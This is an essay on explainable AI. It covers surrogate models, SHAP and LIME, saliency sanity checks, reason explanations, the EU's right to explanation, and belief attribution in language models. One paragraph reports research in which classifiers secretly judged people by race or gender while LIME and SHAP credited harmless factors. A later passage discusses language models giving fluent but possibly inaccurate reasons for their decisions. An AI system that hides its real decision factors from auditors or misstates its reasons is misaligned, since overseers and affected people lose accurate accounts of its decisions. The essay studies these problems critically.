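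None of this matters if the aim is to judge the answer. Pale ground and snow are equally bad reasons for calling a dog a wolf, and Zerilli is right that the students had learned enough to dismiss the answer.

### A rule that predicts well and names the wrong factor

The snow explanation was about something the classifier responded to, but a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well without using anything the model responds to. Suppose a model flags anyone with three or more prior arrests and does not receive race as an input. It scores 100 people from two racial groups.

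| | Three or more arrests (flagged) | Fewer than three (not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 |
| Group B | 5 | 45 |

The rule "flag group A" agrees with the model about 45 people in group A and 45 in group B, so it predicts 90 of the 100 results correctly. But the result would never change if we changed only a person's group, while it would change if we raised their arrests from two to three.

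The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on how strongly group membership correlates with arrests. In a town where 25 of the 50 people in each group have three or more arrests, "flag group A" would agree with the same model on 50 of the 100 people, no better than a coin toss. "Flag three or more arrests" would still agree with the model on all 100.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people have made this mistake about COMPAS, the risk tool that Dressel and Farid studied. COMPAS scores defendants in the United States, and its formula is a trade secret. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a statistical model to its scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin objects that this was a finding about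 ProPublica's model. COMPAS itself may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She recommends using models that people can read, and Fleisher reports that she argues these are often just as accurate. Many developers disagree about tasks such as recognising images or translating text, where the inputs are more complex than the short table of numbers in a parole record.

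Zerilli still values an explanation that wrongly cites race, if it predicts the scores, and denies that imperfect fidelity is what makes such explanations misleading. Both sides accept that the explanation names the wrong factor, but they disagree about what it is still good for. In the example, the model flags 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and anyone who cares about fairness should want to know that. But this disparity can be reported without claiming that the model *believes* group A to be dangerous, and that claim could do harm. Someone in group A with four arrests might contest the result by arguing that the model had considered race. The supplier would show that race was not an input, and nobody would ask whether arrests are a fair measure of risk.

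A technical setting can determine whether a standard method makes this mistake. Suppose an auditor adds "group" to the list of inputs, though the model ignores it, and uses SHAP to explain why someone in group A with four arrests was flagged. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in terms of the output we expect given the inputs we know so far. Before we know any inputs, we expect a flag with probability 0.5. Learning the group first raises this to 0.9, and then learning the arrests raises it to 1. If we learn the arrests first, the probability rises to 1 and learning the group adds nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so the group gets 0.2, the average of 0.4 and 0, and the arrests get 0.3. An input with no effect therefore gets two fifths of the credit. Lundberg and Lee also let the user simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent. Learning the group then leaves the expected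 output unchanged, so SHAP gives the group 0 and the arrests 0.5, which matches what we would find by changing each input.

### The evidence against the methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency maps depended very little on the networks they were supposed to explain. They took trained image networks and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map of what the network had learned should change as a result. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change, but maps made with guided backpropagation, another common method, stayed the same.

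Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which meant the networks could only memorise the training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The maps that failed looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a network, so a person who sees a neatly outlined bird will naturally assume that the network was looking at the bird.

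This result depended on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the right label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one. When a picture contains only one digit on a blank background, there is little else to highlight, so a map can look right whether or not it depends on the network.

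Researchers still use the test, but they sometimes conclude more from it than it can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier, finds that they change a lot when the weights are randomized, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions, so passing the test doesn't show that a map is right, though failing it can rule a map out.

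LIME and SHAP have a different weakness that a dishonest developer can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that judged real people's records purely by race or gender, while LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless factors. The deception worked on three datasets, one of them drawn from COMPAS. Zerilli's assumption of good faith may hold for the classifiers, but the people who build and sell them can intend to deceive.

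Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose a bank has refused someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. The theorem covers methods that assign each input a credit, provided that the credits add up to the difference between this output and a baseline output, and that an input that acts separately from the others gets the same credit as it would if it were the only input. SHAP and integrated gradients, a relative of saliency maps, meet both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME. For a reasonably flexible family of models, no way of reading the credits is guaranteed to answer the applicant's question better than guessing. If, for every such model in which income raises the score, a reader correctly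 recognises this 80% of the time, there will be other models in which income lowers the score and the same reader is wrong about 80% of the time.

The arrest rule shows why. SHAP gives a person's ten arrests a credit of 0.5, because the model flags this person but only half of people in general. Yet the model would still flag the person with one fewer arrest, or even seven fewer. The person wants to know whether a small change would matter, and the credit doesn't show this because SHAP compares the person with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always produce any credit by changing a model's outputs for people very unlike this one, while leaving its outputs for similar people unchanged.

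A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that SHAP does well on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples from each dataset, they tested whether the credits could be used to tell which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, no method did much better than chance, but the test treated each pixel as a separate input, and people rarely need explanations of single pixels.

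Testing the model directly, by repeatedly changing the input in question and rerunning the model, did work. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark. The test would detect over 90% of sensitive models and raise no false alarms, provided the output can't change too steeply.

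*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, as many in a parole record are, no ranking of them by importance can match how much the model relies on each one, stay the same after retraining, and avoid ties all at once. If income and debt carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies more on debt. A ranking that matches what each model relies on has to change between them. The paper surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

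The instability reflects real differences between the models, not an error in SHAP. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties where they occur, which is sensible for someone studying the data. But a prisoner's score came from one particular model, and the average may not be true of that model.

Despite all this, the methods are still in use. Caraker and colleagues describe SHAP rankings as the most widely used way of explaining a model's predictions. Babic and colleagues treat LIME and SHAP as the leading methods in 2026 and reject both as rationalisation. In their example, a black-box model refuses Steve a loan, and LIME fits a linear formula that would have refused him too. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different weights, because the model is nonlinear and each linear formula approximates it only near one applicant.

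The different weights don't show that anything is wrong. In a network like the parole one, an extra arrest can matter for one prisoner and not for another, so correct explanations of the two cases must differ. Babic and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the formula is just one way of adding up Steve's details to get the output he received. Many other formulas would also produce a refusal, including some based on details the bank's model didn't use.

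### Can a false model still explain?

Fleisher accepts that a surrogate computes something different from the network and sometimes gives different answers, but denies that this makes it a mere rationalisation. Scientists often explain things with false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No real gas behaves exactly like that, but students who learn the law still understand something true about how pressure depends on temperature. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours using a model with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually.

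Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations* and suggests three signs of them: they simplify a model, they mark certain factors as making no difference, and they isolate one causal pattern from the others. LIME seems to fit because its formula is simple, it greys out the patches that hardly matter, and it focuses on small changes to the input.

Many of LIME's falsehoods are harmless. In the wolf experiment, LIME may have given the animal's ears a weight of exactly zero when their true effect was tiny, but that error wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust the classifier. The straight-line formula is also harmless for an applicant who only wants to know whether earning a bit more would help. It could mislead an applicant who plans to pay off every debt at once, because LIME fitted the formula mainly to small changes.

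"Flag group A", by contrast, is false about what the network used, even though it seems to have all of Fleisher's signs. It is very simple, treats arrests as irrelevant and isolates a single pattern. It also gets 90 people out of 100 right. Imagine a laboratory that puts red labels on its heated gas canisters. "Red canisters have higher pressure" would predict the readings well, but it isn't an idealised gas law, because changing the label does nothing to the pressure. Heating the gas does raise the pressure, and the ideal gas law describes that correctly.

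Fleisher's definitions rule out the bad cases, even if the signs don't. For Fleisher, an explanation gives information about causes, and one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, changes the second. Fleisher adds that if a bank blames a refusal on low income, low income must have driven the decision. By this standard a surrogate may be wrong, within limits, about how the output depends on a factor, but not about whether it does. Fleisher assumes that LIME usually meets the standard when things go well, but concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which factor mattered most and that people can fool them. The defence therefore works against the claim that surrogates can never explain, but each surrogate must still be shown to meet the standard.

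This is easier to check for a network than for bats, because anyone with access to a network can change one input and run it again, while nobody can rerun the evolution of vampire bats with one factor changed. Fleisher, however, says that we are in roughly the same position with surrogates as with scientific models in general, since we have no other way of understanding bat evolution or the climate.

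Even this check can fail. The arrest rule is a single line, so we can see that it doesn't use race. But a network with 80 inputs, none of them a prisoner's race, might combine them into an activation that tracks race and raises the score. An explanation that cited race would then be closer to the truth than one that cited any single input. Changing the inputs one at a time might never reveal this, so someone would have to find the activation and change it.

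## Are these the network's own reasons, and are they enough to judge a decision?

Suppose a bank clerk turns down Steve's loan application because Steve has a foreign accent. Steve also owes three times what he earns in a year, but the clerk didn't notice. The accent is the clerk's *motivating reason*, the consideration the clerk acted on. The debts are a *normative reason*, a fact that counts in favour of refusing whether or not anyone acts on it, so the decision was defensible even though the clerk made it for a bad reason.

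Motivating reasons aren't quite the same thing as beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever quote an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal helps explain the punch, but his motivating reason was the betrayal itself, not a fact about his own mind. Similarly, "the network believes that Steve's debts are high" describes a supposed state of the network, while the corresponding motivating reason is Steve's high debts.

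Calling the debts the network's reason means claiming that they led to the output and that the network in some sense treated them as counting against the loan. LIME and SHAP can at best support the first claim.

### A manager who disagrees with the software

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want AI systems to come with explanations that give the systems' motivating reasons. In their example, a company's hiring software rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender, without any human involvement in the decision. There may be nobody to blame, since the developers may have been unable to foresee this output and may even have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues think somebody should be open to blame, partly because this makes people careful and partly because April deserves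 someone she can hold to account. So they propose that the software should only make a recommendation, and that a manager, Herbert, should decide.

Putting Herbert in charge isn't enough, because people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who switches on a light and electrocutes a neighbour, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, isn't to blame for it. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from software he has good reason to trust, he knows he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her.

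Herbert's problem is worse when the software's ranking differs from his. He has put April among his top three applicants because of her work experience, excellent grades from Yale, knowledge of a foreign language and time working abroad. These are good reasons but not conclusive ones. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would turn Herbert's reasons for hiring her into a reason against. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He could overrule the software whenever the rankings differ, but then the company gains nothing by having it.

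Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes rely on track records, if either he or the software had clearly done better in the past. In hiring, though, it is hard to tell whether anyone picked the best applicant.

An explanation would help Herbert find out why he and the software disagree. They may disagree about the facts, for example if he wrongly thinks that April has more experience than the other applicants. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how those facts should affect the decision. Baum and colleagues imagine that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Neither the software nor Herbert gives April any credit for the degree. The software counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor character, but Herbert, who has few scruples, likes it because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

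They use this case to criticise *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have changed the output. "If her mother had not bribed the university, the software would have recommended April" is true, but Herbert can't learn from it whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April separately, or did both. Suppose one program gives 2 points for a Yale degree, cancels them if there was a bribe, and deducts 1 point for the bribe. Another program gives the 2 points regardless and deducts 3 for a bribe.

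| Applicant | Bribe cancels the degree and costs 1 point | Bribe costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Yale, no bribe | 2 | 2 |
| Yale, bribe (April) | −1 | −1 |
| No Yale degree, bribe | −1 | −3 |

The counterfactual explanation is true of both programs. But if Herbert thinks nobody should lose points for a parent's bribe, he should correct April's score to 0 under the first program and to 2 under the second. He can find out which program he has without looking inside it, by running it on an applicant whose parent paid a bribe but who has no Yale degree.

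The problem with the proposal is where the explanations will come from. Baum and colleagues insist that an explanation must refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations". They also accept that people usually can't read this information off a neural network. Their fallback is a surrogate model, with LIME as a starting point, but a surrogate can identify the wrong factor, as "flag group A" did. Suppose the software marks April down for her postcode, while the surrogate gives the risk that she will leave early as the reason for her low rank. Herbert will probably reject her with a clear conscience, whereas with no explanation he might have stayed suspicious. So their argument supports faithful explanations, at least about which facts mattered and in what role.

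### Does a network treat anything as a reason?

Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" to mean, roughly, information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. They don't suppose that hiring software is aware of its reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff 2025) argues, against both them and Zerilli, that information playing this role is not enough. Philosophers have two main kinds of view about what it is to act for a reason, and Graff thinks that neither can be applied to the methods of explainable AI.

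On causal or dispositional views, something is a person's reason because of a state that causes the action or disposes the person to perform it. But if the clerk refuses Steve's loan because a headache has put the clerk in a bad mood, the headache is a cause of the refusal and not the clerk's reason for it, because the clerk doesn't think that headaches count against lending. A motivating reason involves a *normative attitude*, which means taking something to count for or against an action. Graff objects that it is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.

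Baum and colleagues can reply that their definition doesn't require the attitude. But that makes it very easy to have reasons. A reading of 18 degrees also helps determine what a thermostat does, and few people would say the thermostat sees the cold as a consideration in favour of heating. Still, the hiring software has more of the structure of reasoning than a thermostat or a headache does. It can weigh some facts more heavily than others and let one fact cancel another, and Herbert can check this by changing the inputs.

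Other researchers look for such structure inside networks. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that assigns each unit a "reason vector", meant to capture what the unit's activity supports. The paper reports that intervening on a unit based on its vector changes the network's output in the expected way. If so, the method identifies causes of the output, using evidence beyond input-output behaviour. This partly answers Graff's objection, but something can predictably cause an output without the network taking it to count in favour of anything.

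It is hard to say what more a normative attitude would require, but one plausible sign is how someone responds when the reason is challenged. A clerk who learns that accents have nothing to do with repayment should stop considering them, and will feel some pressure to do so even if the prejudice persists. A credit network with fixed weights can't respond to the same news, so someone would have to retrain it. Peters drew a similar contrast between officials and networks. Graff's objection therefore looks strong against ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't address whether Steve's debts or his postcode produced the refusal, which may be all Steve wants to know.

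### Asking why, and why again

On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed good from the decision-maker's own perspective, rather than identifying a special state inside the agent. Graff draws two requirements from this. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker counted something as a reason. We must also be able to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. According to Graff, black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither requirement.

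A better clerk might refuse Steve because of his debts. If Steve asks why debts matter, the clerk can say that people with large debts often fail to repay, and that the bank would then lose money. Steve may not like these answers, but he can see the point of them. If a credit network gives Steve a bad score instead, LIME may show that his postcode counted most, but it can't show why. Zerilli could add that the network believes people from that postcode default and aims to score accurately. But if Steve asks why the network aims for accuracy, the only answer is that the bank trained it to predict defaults, which are the bank's own concern.

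People can question a language model, so it's no longer true that nobody can supply the further answers. If a bank let a language model decide on loans, the model could answer each of Steve's questions about as fluently as the clerk, and cite concerns he would recognise, such as the bank's losses or the harm of lending to someone who can't afford the loan. But Graff requires the answers to be *accurate*. Fluency is poor evidence of accuracy in people and even poorer evidence in language models, whose stated reasons researchers have to test by experiment.

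The bank could test the model's stated reasons by altering the application. If the stated reason for a refusal is that Steve might not repay, the bank can resubmit the same application with a wealthy guarantor who promises to cover the whole loan. If the model still refuses, now citing Steve's recent change of job, the repayment risk probably did not determine its decision. If, across many altered applications, its decisions change as its stated reasons would lead us to expect, an interpretative view gives us little basis for denying that those are its reasons. Whether this half of Graff's argument works against a language model therefore depends on the results of such tests.

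That holds only if the language model makes the decision. A bank might instead keep its old credit network and attach a language model to talk to customers. Customers would get equally fluent answers, but from a system that had no part in calculating the score.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, proposes a stricter standard, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, giving a reason means taking on commitments, which one must repair or withdraw if they conflict with something else one has said. Muhammad applies this standard to one short answer from the language model Claude Sonnet, about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The standard seems sensible, but a single answer gives little evidence of whether the model meets it, because we learn whether someone keeps a commitment from what they say and do afterwards.

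Graff raises a more radical objection, which no number of good answers would resolve. *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a dissertation from March 2026, suggests that current and foreseeable AI systems have no *moral* reasons because they do not share our "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for, roughly, the shared ways of living that give our words and judgments their point. If Graff is right, a language model that refuses a loan out of apparent concern for Steve's welfare isn't acting on a moral reason, however consistently it behaves. But the objection applies only to moral reasons, and it doesn't prevent anyone from finding out which facts made a difference to Steve's application.

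Graff recommends thinking of the outputs of explainable AI as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, because talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on the systems too much. For a credit network, a causal explanation leaves out very little. "Your postcode raised your risk score" gives Steve everything that the evidence supports, whereas "The network judged that people from your area are unreliable" wrongly suggests that the network assessed his neighbours and might have been persuaded otherwise.

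### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues also deny that LIME and SHAP supply motivating reasons, but they don't think we need such reasons to judge a decision. We need the motivating reason to explain a decision but only normative reasons to justify it, and people can work those out for themselves by moral argument.

They compare this to an appeal in the American federal courts. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, but the appeal judge doesn't usually try to find out what moved the trial judge. The appeal judge takes the reasons in the written opinion as given and asks whether they are sound. A motivating reason can also explain an action without justifying it. Babic and colleagues describe a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His wish to be tested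 explains the donation, but he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.

Understanding a system doesn't make it trustworthy either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it cuts patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody should trust this program, because everyone can see that it uses an unfair rule. By contrast, scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people reasonably trust it because they can rely on clinical trials and regulators.

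Their main example is a patient called Tom, whom a model has put in 57th place in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places all go to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50, including Tom's, all go to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Nobody has to understand the model to see that this result is very hard to defend. To defend it, someone would have to compare the patients' needs, chances of surviving the operation and years of life they stand to gain, and answer the charge of racial discrimination.

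Babic and colleagues support their view by saying that nothing like the beliefs and desires of Dennett's intentional stance "can emerge from mechanistic post hoc explanations". This seems mistaken. LIME's output contains no beliefs, but on Dennett's account people ascribe the beliefs, and they can use LIME's output to help them do so, as Zerilli does with the snow.

Babic and colleagues' own examples raise a more serious difficulty. They say we may hold that Tom's race should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. To know whether a model complies with that principle, we have to know whether race affected its output. In another example, hospitals treat the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They say this may be acceptable if the White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospitals'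 measure misses illness in Black patients. So whether the policy is justified depends on why it produced those results. They allow that a justification can draw on the process as well as the outcome, but examining the process already provides a partial explanation.

The comparison with an appeal court has a related weakness. A trial judge has to publish an opinion, and the appeal judge can hold the trial judge to it. A kidney-allocation model's output includes no such opinion, so someone at the hospital has to come up with reasons after seeing the result, and a hospital that wants to defend its queue will usually be able to find some. Babic and colleagues also admit that an appeal judge would care about the trial judge's real motives if there were evidence of a bribe.

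Zerilli also distinguishes a decision's justification from the mechanism that produced it, but still wants people to judge the decision by the system's own reasons. Babic and colleagues would set those reasons aside and ask whether good reasons support the decision.

The two approaches lead to different judgments when a system gets the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the classifier that called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow in the picture was shown a real wolf. Judged by the normative reasons, its answer was fine. Zerilli would still object to the reason, and that objection is more useful to anyone who plans to keep using the classifier, because it would also call other animals wolves when there was snow. Similarly, if the bank's model refused Steve because of his postcode, his debts may still justify the refusal, but the model could also refuse a neighbour who has no debts.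 Babic and colleagues could discover the problem by reviewing many decisions together, though the model may make many unfair refusals before a pattern shows up.

### What EU law requires

People want a legal right to an explanation largely so that they can judge and contest the reasons for a decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that this often requires something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from an automated system, which threatens the claim that such a right exists. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, add that giving reasons serves its legal purposes by affecting a human decision-maker. A judge who has to write an opinion may notice that the argument for the verdict doesn't work, whereas explaining a credit network's score afterwards doesn't change the score.

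European law still grants a right to an explanation. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what that phrase means.

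On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not achieve that. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

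So the ruling requires an explanation that is true of the process and usable. The phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out an explanation that predicts the scores well but cites a factor the system didn't use, such as race in Zerilli's example. It also seems to rule out Babic and colleagues' substitute. If a model refused Steve because of his postcode, the bank couldn't meet its duty by pointing out that his debts would have justified a refusal.

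The court, however, suggested that a company might tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It didn't ask for an account of a network's activations, or for anything like a belief. The explanation it suggested is counterfactual, and a company can check it by changing the data and running the system again. Such an explanation may leave out whether a fact counted against CK or only cancelled something in her favour, but she could use it to identify which entries in her file to dispute.

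Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions leaves out. It applies when a person or organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the final decision, so it would cover Herbert's rejection of April as well as many loan refusals. A person seriously affected by the decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This wording is less specific about the system's actual procedure than the court was in CK's case. But since Herbert made the decision, its main elements presumably include how he interpreted the software's ranking.

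It isn't clear whether April could rely on Article 86 in December 2026. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment, access to essential services and several other fields to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Provisions that it did not postpone began to apply in August (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it wasn't postponed and already applies. Herbert's company could reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that its hiring software won't legally count as one until December 2027.

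## If beliefs and desires predict a network well, are they really there?

Zerilli thinks that a belief-desire explanation that predicts a network well is often good enough for judging its decisions, however the network works internally. Some philosophers go further and accept *interpretationism*, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a similar definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

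Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. The view doesn't specify how good the predictions have to be.

### Patterns and noise

Dennett (1991) approaches this in *Real Patterns* by asking when a pattern in some dots is really there. Imagine ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A few dots have the wrong colour. Sending someone the colour of every dot would take 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). We could instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Naming one of 900 dots takes at most ten bits, so nine exceptions add at most 90 bits, and the message is still far shorter than 900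 bits. If each dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, the rule doesn't shorten the message.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, even if nobody has thought of that description. Often we can use a rule without listing its exceptions and accept some errors. How many errors we can accept depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much work a more accurate description would take.

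Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people and machines do. He imagines a chess computer built from trillions of cells on a grid, each on or off. One simple rule determines which cells will be on at the next step, so an observer could predict the computer's next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps. Predicting the move from the intentional stance is riskier but takes far less work.

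Fodor would want to find the same pattern among the structures inside the machine. Dennett replies by describing two programs that print a striped picture. One prints perfect bars and then adds noise. The other scatters black dots most thickly around five positions in each row, then repeatedly picks a few neighbouring dots at random and gives them all the majority colour. This produces bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step in the program draws a bar. A careful observer could tell the two kinds of picture apart by where the edges fall, but Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bars.

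That seems right if the goal is only to describe the pictures. But only one of the programs drew bars and then added noise. Giving that explanation for any other program would get the process wrong, even if the pattern is real in Dennett's sense.

The rule "flag group A", which predicted 90 of 100 results from a model that used only arrest counts, also passes Dennett's test. A list of the results takes 100 bits. If the recipient already knows each person's group, we could instead send the rule and its ten exceptions, at seven bits each, and use over 20 fewer bits. Interpretationists don't have to conclude that the model believes group A is dangerous, because "flag three or more arrests" is just as short and has no exceptions. But they can say this only because somebody has thought of the better rule. An observer who knew only the rule about group A would have no warning that the model didn't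 use group membership.

### One number behind sixteen answers

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested whether beliefs predict what language models do. Suppose a model reads the profile of a 70-year-old man and answers questions about whether he has chronic kidney disease and whether to screen him for it. If the model acts as though it has some degree of belief that he is ill, a single number should account for all its answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z* and estimate it for each case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

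The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the cases were kidney patients from a US health survey. In the second, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in condition A or condition B. Nine models answered 16 prompts about every case, giving 8,000 answers per model in each domain.

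Three prompts were questions about how likely something was, one to be answered with a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing between ranges. A fourth was a request for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were requests for decisions under stated conditions, in three framings that should be equivalent for anyone who wants the best result on average.

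| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | Bet: points won if the patient is ill (1 point lost if not) | How many times worse it is to miss a case than to screen needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

A bet that wins *r* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses one point is worth taking if *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* = 4, *p* must be greater than 20%.

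For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the equation that links *z* to the answer is

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model chose "yes", and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number αⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes to this prompt, and βⱼ, which must be positive, reflects how sharply its answer depends on *z*. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, the model would recommend screening about 10% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is 0.25 and 90% of the time when *z* is 0.5. The model's decision threshold is the value of *z* at which it says yes half the time, which is 0.25 in this example.

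When the prompt asks for a probability, the equation is

Pr(*a*ⱼ | *z*) = Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

This is a bell-like or skewed curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with an average of *z*. The larger φ is, the closer the model's reports stay to *z*. If *z* is 0.3 and φ is 20, the reports typically fall within about 0.1 of 0.3.

Smolin and Wilder restrict these equations because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any set of answers, so a good fit would otherwise mean nothing. They require that a higher *z* never makes "yes" less likely, and that once we know *z*, one answer doesn't help us predict another.

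They fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on cases they had held back. For each held-back case, they estimated *z* from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers per case or more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

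All of this could still come from fitting each prompt separately. A belief should also help with decisions of a kind the observer has never seen the system make. So Smolin and Wilder used a version of the equation with the same α and β for every framing:

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τⱼ)]

τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 0.2 for a bet that wins four points. They fitted this on two framings and predicted answers in the other, for instance predicting bets without having seen any. They did the same with domains, and then with an unseen framing in an unseen domain. For the most capable models the predictions remained very accurate, ordering the cases almost perfectly and accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models they were considerably worse than before. It is this result that makes the best case for calling *z* a belief,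 since a summary of past answers wouldn't be expected to carry over so well.

GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely. Its fitted thresholds were near those in the instructions, however the prompt framed the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. Their answers still rose and fell with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models also have degrees of belief, though not ones that work like probabilities.

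It is less clear what has the belief. In a further test, two models reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, giving five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So *z* partly describes the text a model has just produced, as well as its fixed weights.

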